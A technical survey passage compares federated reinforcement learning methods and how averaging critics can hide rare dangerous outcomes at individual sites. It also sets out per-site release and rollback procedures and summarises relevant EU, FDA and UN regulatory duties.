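None of the robot comparisons includes clients that train alone, so FedGuide may have done better largely because it did not force clients to share a policy, rather than because the shared models of behaviour helped. Over the last 20 rounds, a variant that averages the policies every five rounds had returns that fluctuated more than FedGuide's in all nine settings. On the standard arm task, the standard deviation was 38% of the mean return, compared with 5% for FedGuide. This supports keeping policies local, but it doesn't show how much the shared models helped.

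The experiments also don't measure the tail of the return distribution. FedGuide maximises expected return, and its "worst-round" score is the lowest average return across clients in any round. If one client's robots occasionally crash, that average barely changes. The behaviour model doesn't discourage the risky shortcut either. If robots at the third warehouse use the shortcut often, it becomes typical behaviour, and the penalty encourages policies to keep using it.

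### A barycenter of network weights

*Heterogeneous Federated Reinforcement Learning Using Wasserstein Barycenters* (Pereira and Amini, 2025) also combines clients by optimal transport, but its method, FedWB, works on network parameters. FedWB shifts each weight matrix so that no entry is negative, writes the entries in a single row and divides them by their sum, which gives the row the form of a probability distribution over positions. The server takes the Wasserstein barycenter of the clients' rows and converts the result back into weights.

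This is very different from a barycenter of returns, because the tenth weight in a matrix does not lie between the ninth and eleventh in the sense that a return of 5 lies between returns of 0 and 10. Suppose a unit has three inputs: distance to the goal, load and distance to the nearest forklift. Client A's weights are (1, 0, 0) and client B's are (0, 0, 1). The plain average is (0.5, 0, 0.5), which uses both distances. The Wasserstein-2 barycenter is (0, 1, 0), so the merged unit responds only to the load, which both clients ignored.

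Listing the inputs in another order would change the merged network but not the clients' predictions. Pereira and Amini tested FedWB on CartPole with poles of different lengths and report a shared network that works in all the environments. The network estimates expected returns, so this result is not evidence about return distributions.

### Storing every client's critic

The server could also keep all the critics instead of combining them. This preserves every mode and tail the clients have learned, and the server or a client can calculate a mixture, a median or a worst case later.

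Separate critics can also help a new warehouse work out which of the others it resembles. Suppose it is equally likely to match any of the three original warehouses, so the chance that its shortcut is risky is one third. A single collision settles the matter, and the robots can switch to the third warehouse's prediction of −90. After 20 trips without a collision, the chance of a risky shortcut falls to

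$$\frac{0.9^{20}}{0.9^{20}+2}\approx 6\%.$$

The quantile average of −23.3 offers no such choice. (A stored critic predicts returns under its own client's policy, so a new client with a very different policy can't rely on it.)

Small networks take little storage. The robots' critics in *Beyond Easy Clients* have two layers of 256 units. A version with 50 quantile outputs would have about 111,000 parameters and take up 0.44 megabytes, so 100 of them would need 44 megabytes. Communication grows faster than storage as clients are added. If all 100 clients download all 100 critics, one round takes 4.4 gigabytes, 100 times as much as if each client downloaded one shared critic. Each prediction also requires running 100 networks. With models of billions of parameters, this much communication and computation could be impractical.

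Privacy may be the greater obstacle. Secure aggregation hides individual uploads, but here the server must see each one. Anyone who obtains the third warehouse's critic can query it about the shortcut and learn that collisions happen there. Removing the warehouse's name may not help if its layout identifies it. The server could train one critic to reproduce the mixture at chosen states, much as FedQHD matches averaged predictions, and then delete the originals. This saves space, but the new critic no longer records which client has which tail.

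### Shared features, local predictions

A client can instead share the part of its critic that describes situations and keep the part that predicts what they are worth. Wang, Yang and Su (2026), in *Collaborative Yet Personalized Policy Training*, do this with a critic of the form

$$V_k(s)=\phi(s)\cdot B\,\omega_k .$$

Here φ(s) is a list of basic features. The shared matrix $B$ combines them into a smaller number of useful features, and client $k$'s own weights $\omega_k$, called its head, turn those into a predicted return. Each client also keeps its own policy. In every round, the clients update their heads, policies and copies of $B$, and the server averages only the copies of $B$.

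Averaging $B$ could cause the same problem as averaging networks whose hidden units are in different orders. If two clients' copies of $B$ held the same two features in opposite orders, the average would contain the same blend of the two features twice. The method prevents this by letting clients change $B$ only in directions it does not yet cover, so they can add new features but can't rearrange the old ones.

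Wang and colleagues prove that the critic's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{TK}$ for $T$ rounds and $K$ clients, so doubling the number of clients helps as much as doubling the number of rounds. Their bound has no error floor from differences between clients, unlike the result for shared policies by Labbi and colleagues. But the bound includes a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^4$, which is 10,000 at γ = 0.9. Leaving aside the other constants, the bound then falls below 1 only when $TK$ exceeds 100 million. The proof also assumes that the same small set of features can express every client's expected returns exactly, whatever its policy.

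In experiments on a simulated hopping robot, the way the robot translated commands into movements varied between clients. Wang and colleagues report that their method performed better than separate training or FedAvg, and that new clients learned faster when they reused the shared features and trained only new heads.

The critic predicts expected returns, but the same design could represent the tails of the return distribution if each client had one head per quantile level. The third warehouse's lowest head could then predict −90 while the safe warehouses' heads predict 10, and the server would not average these heads. Wang and colleagues do not test this extension of the formula.

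Even local quantile heads would depend on the shared features. Suppose one warehouse in 100 has a floor that is dangerous when wet, and $B$ has room for only one feature. Training would favour a feature that the other 99 use, such as aisle length. The critic then couldn't distinguish a wet floor from a dry one, whatever the local head did. If $B$ had room for more features, it could include wetness, but the affected client would contribute only 1% of each average, so the feature might take a long time to appear. Even then, because local heads aren't shared, a new warehouse would receive the wetness feature without the prediction that wet floors are dangerous.

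### Giving some clients more weight

*Beyond Easy Clients* keeps one shared policy but changes each client's weight in the average. In its method, FedDIA, every client tests the shared policy for 200 episodes, trains it locally and tests the result for another 200. The server scales the improvements to a range from 0 to 1, with any decline counting as no improvement. It also scales difficulty from 0 to 1, treating a low return before local training as a sign of a hard environment. If $I_i$ is the improvement and $D_i$ the difficulty, the weights in the main experiments are

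$$w_i\propto e^{\,I_i(1+D_i)} .$$

A client with the largest improvement and the hardest environment gets $e^2\approx7.4$ times the weight of one that has not improved. If there are eight clients and the other seven have not improved, it gets 51% of the total weight.

The eight clients in the main experiment trained in simulated arenas, four of them empty and the others with obstacles. After 60 rounds, FedDIA's policy reached its goal in 75.5% of episodes across five types of arena, compared with 68.7% for FedAvg. Weighting clients by their returns reached only 57.9%, because it gave more weight to clients in the empty arenas, where high returns are easy to get.

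| Test | FedAvg | FedDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Success, five arenas | 68.7% | 75.5% |
| Success, fixed grid of obstacles | 61.4% | 75.1% |
| Success, five arenas, one defective client in training | 55.0% | 75.6% |
| Success, new warehouse layout | 49.4% | 61.6% |
| Collisions, new warehouse layout | 32.2% | 20.6% |

With only three random seeds, the overall gain of 6.8 points is about two standard errors. The drop in warehouse collisions is clearer, at more than three standard errors. The benefit of the difficulty bonus is less certain. In a smaller test, improvement alone scored 29.6%, while scores with the bonus ranged from 22.4% to 37.2% depending on its strength, with no clear pattern.

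FedDIA can still neglect a client with rare accidents. The reward is 200 for reaching the goal and −40 for a collision. Ignoring the smaller rewards, a client that cuts collisions from 2% to 1% of episodes raises its average return by 2.4 if its robots reach the goal instead. A client that raises success from 60% to 70% by replacing collisions gains 24. The first client's improvement would therefore be a tenth of the second's, and its high average return would make its environment look easy.

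Rahimi and Kalogerias (2026), in *FEDERAGE*, increase the influence of badly predicted examples during local training and leave the server's average unchanged. Their study concerns image classification, so its losses measure prediction errors, and high losses are bad. The method minimises a blend of the mean loss and the CVaR of the losses, which here means the average over the highest fraction α. Each client multiplies its gradient for a small batch of examples by

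$$w=(1-c)+\frac{c}{\alpha}\,\mathbf 1\{\text{loss}\ge\beta\},$$

where $c$ is the share of CVaR in the blend and β is a threshold that training adjusts until a fraction α of the losses reach it. With $c$ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, a batch above the threshold gets a weight of 5.5 and any other batch gets 0.5. The clients upload only one number more than in FedAvg, and the server averages it with the parameters, so the method works with secure aggregation. The price is a weaker convergence guarantee. For convex losses, the bound on the error grows by a factor of $(1-c)+c/\alpha$, again 5.5 in this example.

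The experiments had 30 clients, each with images from at most two classes, and only three clients' updates reached the server in each round. When all clients were equally likely to take part, the method performed about as well as SCAFFOLD, a standard method that corrects for differences between clients. When the three clients with the rarest classes seldom took part, Rahimi and Kalogerias report that it beat all the baselines on three image datasets. On a clothing image dataset, it also remained accurate for those three clients.

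### The worst client and the worst outcome

CVaR weighting can protect either badly served clients or rare bad examples, depending on batch size. Suppose every example at client A has a loss of 2, while client B has a loss of 100 on 1% of its examples and 0 on the rest. If each batch is a single example, the highest losses are all at B. If each batch is a client's entire dataset, A's average loss is 2 and B's is 1, so the method gives priority to A. Rahimi and Kalogerias similarly note that large batches reduce the variation that the weighting can act on.

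The weighting also responds to surprising returns, whether good or bad, because both produce a high prediction loss. Suppose we trained an expected-value critic with this method at the third warehouse, using squared error, single examples, $c$ = 0.5 and α = 0.1. The correct expected return is 0, but the critic would settle at −40, halfway between −90 and 10, which is too pessimistic. If the rare outcome were instead a bonus that made the return 110, the critic would be too optimistic, settling at 60 when the correct value is 20.

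Suppose we can measure returns directly and have to choose one policy for two warehouses. The first is slow but has no accidents. The second normally gives a return of 10, but a collision makes it −90.

| Policy | Return at first warehouse | Second warehouse | Average expected return | Lowest client's expected return | Lowest client's CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | always 2 | 1% collisions | 5.5 | 2 | −10 |
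| Q | always 3.5 | 3% collisions | 5.25 | 3.5 | −50 |
| R | always 1 | always 9 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Maximising the average expected return selects P. Maximising the worst client's expected return selects Q, because the slow warehouse has the lower mean, but Q triples the collision rate at the other warehouse. To select R, the server has to compare the tails of the clients' return distributions, for instance by maximising $\min_i\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z_i)$. Even that rule would ignore the other warehouse's collision rate if the slow warehouse had the worst CVaR under every policy.

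### Combining rewards for language models

A similar choice arises in training language models when groups of people disagree about which answers are good. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) treats each country or demographic group as a client. The server holds the only copy of the language model and sends its answers to the groups. Each group returns a reward between 0 and 1 for how well an answer matches its opinions, as predicted by a separate model. The server combines these rewards to train the language model. It never averages the groups' policies, so the pillar problem can't occur, but the combined reward can still hide disagreement.

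Suppose one answer earns rewards of 1 and 0 from two groups, and another earns 0.5 from both. The average rule scores the answers equally, while the minimum rule scores the second higher. APPA's adaptive rule gives more weight to groups whose past rewards are low, and returns to the plain average once the groups' rewards are nearly equal. If one group's past and current rewards are both 0.6 and the other's are both 0.8, a small gain for the first group counts about 11 times as much as the same gain for the second. If the first group's rewards are 0.7 instead, they are close enough to 0.8 for the plain average to apply, so both gains count equally.

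On a task that required matching the spread of opinion in different countries, the adaptive rule had the highest average and worst-group scores for all three language models (0.861 and 0.843 for Gemma-2-2B). But on a similar task with US demographic groups, the minimum rule gave the smallest model an average of 0.823, compared with 0.780 for the adaptive rule. When Llama-3.2-3B had to rank answers for the US groups, the minimum rule's worst-group score was slightly higher (0.294 against 0.285), but its average was much lower (0.434 against 0.499).

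The worst group's score is itself an average over questions, so a model could score well on it and still occasionally give that group a terrible answer.

### The methods side by side

None of these methods trains a critic that predicts a return distribution. The collision rates in *Beyond Easy Clients* come closest to a measure of the tail, but they measure how often accidents happen without showing how low the returns were.

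| Method | What clients share | Main cost | Separate modes | Tails of returns | Return-tail measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedGuide (He and Joshi) | Models of behaviour | Recorded data and a diffusion model at each client | Kept between experts, may blur within one | Not modelled | None |
| FedWB (Pereira and Amini) | All network weights | An optimal transport calculation on the weights | No protection | Not modelled | None; learns expected returns |
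| Storing every critic | Separate critics | Storage, downloads and loss of privacy | Kept | Kept if the client learned them | Depends on the critics; a proposal only |
| Shared features (Wang and colleagues) | Features, but not heads or policies | Each client must learn its own head | Different policies stay separate | Not modelled; local quantile heads could keep them | None; learns expected returns |
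| FedDIA (*Beyond Easy Clients*) | Policies and average returns | An extra evaluation, about 15% of each round's time | May blur | Rare accidents add little weight | None, but reports collision rates |
| CVaR weighting (Rahimi and Kalogerias) | Model parameters and a loss threshold | Weaker convergence guarantee | May blur | Targets high losses, not low returns | None; supervised learning |
| APPA (Srewa and colleagues) | Rewards | Every group scores the model's answers | No policy averaging, but one combined reward | Not modelled | None, but reports the worst group's average |

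## What follows for safety-critical deployment

The methods compared so far controlled simulated robots or learned from stored data, so a collision could not hurt anyone. Most work on federated reinforcement learning in driving, robotics, health care and energy also relies on simulation or stored data. As of October 2026, there appears to be no public record of a safety-critical system in everyday use that learns through federated reinforcement learning.

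### Field use and simulation

Many proposals concern driving, which Millard and colleagues name as an application along with personal robotics. *PALCAS* (2026) trains federated policies that advise automated vehicles on lane changes, and tests them in a traffic simulator. The simulator removed vehicles after a collision so they wouldn't block the cars behind them. *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates its method's robustness only for autonomous driving and edge caching (storing data close to its users), and leaves open how the method would perform in drones for public safety. Beyond federated learning, *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that the overwhelming majority of studies were conducted only in simulation.

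A few experiments have used real hardware, but their worst outcomes were a bumped model car and a fallen rod. In *Federated Transfer Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), three remote-controlled model cars learned to avoid collisions on a fenced indoor track. In *Federated Reinforcement Learning for Training Control Policies on Multiple IoT Devices* (2020), Lim, Kim and colleagues trained three motorised arms to balance a hinged rod. The server averaged the devices' gradients and, when one device had finished learning, copied that device's policy to the others.

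Larger physical fleets can learn together without averaging models. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots send their experience to a shared system and receive updated policies while they work. Because the experience is available centrally, engineers can look up a rare failure. But operators label each attempt only as a success or a failure, so a dropped object and an injured person would get the same label, and pooled data can also lack information about the worst outcomes.

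*Beyond Prediction* (2025) lists remote monitoring and elderly care among the health care applications of federated reinforcement learning. Some of its examples, such as fall detection and image analysis, are recognition tasks in which the software doesn't choose a treatment.

Energy research has the same gap between simulation and practice. Steib, Ohlson Timoudas and Wang (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Building-to-District Energy Networks*, examined 22 studies of heating and cooling control. Only one went beyond simulation, and it was not the one they describe as federated. Sievers, in *Federated Reinforcement Learning for Energy Management*, reports lower costs and better performance in buildings not used in training. However, Cheruiyot and colleagues list the move from simulation to physical systems as an open problem in the field, because real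 sites differ in ways that training does not fully capture.

### A fleet average can hide a dangerous site

Suppose a company installs a new shared model at ten equally busy sites, each with accidents on 2% of trips. The accident rate falls to 1% at nine of the sites but rises to 8% at the tenth. The overall rate falls to (9 × 1% + 8%)/10 = 1.7%, even though the rate at the tenth site has quadrupled.

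The more sites a fleet has, the worse one site can get without raising the fleet's accident rate. With ten sites, the tenth site's rate could reach 11% before the fleet's rate returned to 2%. With 100 sites, if 99 improved to 1%, the fleet's rate would fall from 2% to 1.99% even if the last site had an accident on every trip.

The company can help the other nine sites without harming the tenth. If the tenth keeps its old model, the fleet's accident rate falls to (9 × 1% + 2%)/10 = 1.1%. So even a manager who only wants the fewest accidents overall should decide site by site whether to replace the old model.

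*Beyond Easy Clients* shows that a fault in one client can harm some clients much more than others. One of eight simulated robots took random actions during training, as if its motors had failed. With plain averaging, success in the fixed grid of obstacles fell from 61.4% to 33.6%, while success in empty arenas barely changed, from 99.2% to 99.0%. Half the clients worked in empty arenas, where the fault would have gone unnoticed. Average success, weighted by the number of clients in each kind of arena, fell by only 10 points, from 83% to 73%.

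### How a distorted critic causes harm

A critic can do harm in several ways if a company also uses it for safety checks. At the third warehouse, the shortcut's CVaR at α = 10% is −90, but the averaged quantile critic estimates it as −23.3, which is the critic's lowest output.

Suppose the only alternative to the shortcut is a very long route with a certain return of −30. A robot that compares CVaRs should take the long route, but with the averaged critic it takes the shortcut. Suppose the company also releases a model only if its CVaR is above −50. If engineers calculate the CVaR from the averaged critic, the model passes, although the true figure is −90. If the robot is set to stop and call a person whenever the lowest predicted return is below −40, it never calls at the shortcut, because the averaged critic predicts no return that low.

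All three safeguards depend on the shared critic's output, so they fail together even though they look independent. At least one should work without it. For example, a distance sensor could stop the robot directly, and the release test could use realised returns.

Raising the threshold for calling a person would not solve the problem. At −20, the robot at the third warehouse would call, but so would the robots at the two safe warehouses every time they reached the shortcut. Staff there would soon want to turn the calls off.

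Agents that share a policy can also fail at the same time. In *Every minute counts*, Bruninx, Karimi Madahi and colleagues (2026) trained a distributional critic to control a simulated 370-megawatt wind farm, using real data from the farm and the Belgian grid. The farm earns money by cutting its output when the grid has a surplus, but cutting too much turns the surplus into a shortage. Risk-averse policies reduced these overshoots by 16–27%. The study covers a single farm and does not involve federation. If three farms shared a policy and each cut 100 megawatts in response to a 150-megawatt surplus, they would create a 150-megawatt shortage, although any one of them alone would have helped.

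### A release procedure for each site

The examples above suggest that every site should test a new shared model before using it. A cautious release could have five steps, though nobody appears to have tried the whole sequence on a federated fleet.

1. Before the new model arrives, the site sets the highest accident rate and the lowest CVaR of realised returns that it will accept. For this, it needs its own accident records and an estimate of how much harm each kind of accident does.
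2. Engineers run the new model and the site's current model through the same situations in a simulator. They need realised returns from both, and the situations should include the site's past accidents and hazards that other sites have reported.
3. The new model receives live sensor data and records what it would do, while the current model stays in control. The site needs a log of every decision on which the two differ, and a judgement from a person or a simulator about which choice was safer.
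4. The new model controls a few trips, at low speed or under supervision, and then gradually more. The site counts accidents, near misses and completed trips, and pauses the release according to a rule that it wrote in advance.
5. If the new model breaks a limit, the site returns to the old one. It needs a stored copy of the old model and its settings, and a drill to confirm that the switch works.

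The limits in step 1 should include a minimum amount of completed work, because a robot can avoid collisions by hardly moving. In a simulated living space in *Beyond Easy Clients*, policies trained alone in the grid of obstacles collided in 1.7% of episodes, compared with 12.9% for FedAvg. But they ran out of time in 75.7% of episodes, compared with 25.8% for FedAvg.

In step 2, a site that compares each model only with its predecessor can miss a gradual decline in safety. If it accepts any update that raises the accident rate by no more than a tenth, ten updates can raise the rate from 2% to 5.2%. The site should therefore also compare each new model with the first one it approved.

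The trial without control in step 3 shows what the new model would choose, but not the results of those choices. If the two models agree on 98% of decisions and a trip involves 50 decisions, they agree throughout only about 36% of trips, assuming the disagreements are independent. On the other trips, the recorded outcome results from the old model's decisions. If the new model would have taken the shortcut and the old one didn't, the log contains no return for the shortcut.

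For step 4, a site might pause the release at the third accident in the first 50 trips. At the tenth site's accident rate of 8%, the probability of a pause is 77%. At the old rate of 2%, the probability of a false alarm is 8%. This rule suits minor collisions, but if an accident could kill someone, the site should pause after the first accident or near miss.

Rollback is harder in a federated system than in ordinary software. If a site restores its old model but still downloads the shared parameters each night, the problem returns the next day. The site also has to stop automatic downloads and tell the server what went wrong. If it uses Millard and colleagues' trust region, it has to remove the distorted predictions from the buffer as well, or they will keep influencing its critic.

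These tests can prove less when accidents are rare, because detecting a rise in the accident rate then takes many more trips. By the formula used earlier for comparing two rates, detecting a rise from 2% to 8% takes about 200 trips with each model, while detecting one from 0.02% to 0.08% takes about 22,000. At 100 trips a day, 22,000 trips would take about seven months for each model, and a server that averages nightly would produce more than 200 newer versions in that time.

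A company can let training continue and release new versions less often, but it also needs evidence of safety other than accident counts. Halving a robot's top speed cuts its maximum kinetic energy and braking distance to a quarter, and a barrier between robots and people can prevent some collisions. Engineers can verify these protections directly, and the protections still work if the critic misestimates the tail of the return distribution.

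### The cost of refusing updates

A site that refuses shared models may be unprepared for a hazard that other sites have already encountered. Suppose the hazard appears on one trip in 1,000. A site with 500 trips has a 61% chance of never having encountered it. If ten such sites combine their experience, the chance that the combined experience doesn't include the hazard is 0.7%.

In *Beyond Easy Clients*, robots trained alone in the grid of obstacles reached their goal in 41.5% of episodes, compared with 61.4% for the averaged policy. With only three random seeds, this difference is little more than one standard error. When the federation included a client with a broken motor, the averaged policy did worse in the grid than training alone, so whether sharing helps one site can depend on a fault at another.

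Hospitals provide stronger evidence that small sites benefit from sharing, although the models there predict outcomes and don't choose treatments. In *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025) studied 17,022 patients at 21 Brazilian hospitals. They measured AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Federation raised AUC by an average of 0.06 for a neural network but only 0.002 for logistic regression, a simpler model. The substantial gains were mostly at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients.

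*Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* reports similar results for 22,234 people with HIV at six sites. Federated models did almost as well as models trained on pooled data, and further training at each site often improved them. That supports using the shared model as a starting point and adapting it locally.

A site can also learn about hazards without adopting the shared model. The third warehouse could send the others a simulated version of its shortcut to add to their tests. This would reveal something about the third warehouse, but the tests would include the full loss of −90.

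Each robot could instead use the lower of two CVaR estimates, one from its own critic and one from the shared critic. The third warehouse would then keep its estimate of −90, while a new warehouse that had not yet seen a collision would use −23.3 and prefer a detour worth 5, but robots at the safe warehouses would also take unnecessary detours. In a fleet of 100 with one dangerous site, the shared estimate would be too optimistic to change any robot's choice, so the simulated hazard would be more useful. Neither proposal has been tried in a real fleet.

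### Legal duties

Most of the duties that the EU's AI Act of 2024 sets for high-risk AI systems don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. According to the National Law Review, the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment also changes two other laws, on civil aviation and machinery, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), so a maker of warehouse robots has to check the machinery rules as well.

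Several articles of the Act bear on shared models:

- Article 10 requires data sets to take account of the particular setting in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose demands.
- Article 15 requires consistent accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and measures against harmful feedback loops if it keeps learning.
- Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor it. If the system may present a risk to health or safety, the deployer must suspend its use and report the problem.
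- Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning, it exempts changes that the provider described in advance in the original assessment.
- Article 72 requires the provider, usually the company that sells the system under its own name, to collect and analyse data on its performance in use.

None of these articles sets a maximum accident rate for each site or prescribes the five steps above. But a provider that tested only the fleet average would struggle to show that the model suits the tenth site. To use the exemption in Article 43, the provider would probably have to state how far performance may change as well as how the server averages parameters.

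The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer can get future changes authorised in its first application instead of submitting a new one each time, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains. The FDA published its guidance on these plans in December 2024, and *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) dates the current version to 18 August 2025.

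Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* describes the plan's three parts: the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks, individually and cumulatively. A plan can cover automatic updates, changes to every device and adaptations for a single site. The manufacturer must follow the plan exactly, and changes outside it need a new submission.

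A plan could therefore cover both a shared model and local versions for individual hospitals. However, the update in the ten-site example would pass if the plan tested only the average over hospitals. Separate limits for each hospital would prevent this. The cumulative assessment would also be a good place to address the slow rise from 2% to 5.2%.

For cars, the AI Act leaves most requirements to separate vehicle-approval rules. UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates, requires manufacturers to assess whether an update affects a vehicle's approval. If installation fails or is interrupted, the vehicle must be able to restore the earlier version or reach a safe state. The rollback in step 5 goes further because it covers a model that installs correctly and then drives worse.

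### Who answers for a harmful average

If one company owns the robots, the sites and the server, it is responsible for all of them. Responsibility is less clear when a manufacturer provides the model, hospitals train it and a cloud company averages the parameters.

Under the AI Act, most duties would fall on the manufacturer as the provider. The Act has no special category for a company that averages parameters, and such a company would probably count as a supplier to the provider. A hospital would normally be a deployer, but it could become a provider if its local training substantially modified the system. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by describing local training in the original assessment.

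The EU's new product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and can hold a manufacturer liable for a defect introduced by an update the manufacturer controls. Makers of defective components, which can include digital services the product needs, can also be liable. Courts will have to decide whether this covers parameter averaging. The directive also bars companies from excluding their liability to an injured person by contract. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for an authorised company to take responsibility for how a self-driving vehicle behaves.

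Legal responsibility doesn't settle who should do the checking. The server operator controls the averaging rule, but secure aggregation can prevent it from seeing any site's critic. Each site can measure its own returns but may have no say over the rule. Under a reasonable division, the manufacturer would set the tests and limits, the server operator would document every change to the averaging rule and let sites decline updates, and each site would run the tests and report failures. Sites should be able to decline updates because they can't reasonably be blamed for a bad one they had to accept automatically.

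After an accident, investigators would also need to know whether a warning disappeared during local training or during averaging, so each site should keep dated copies of the critics it uploads and receives in every round.
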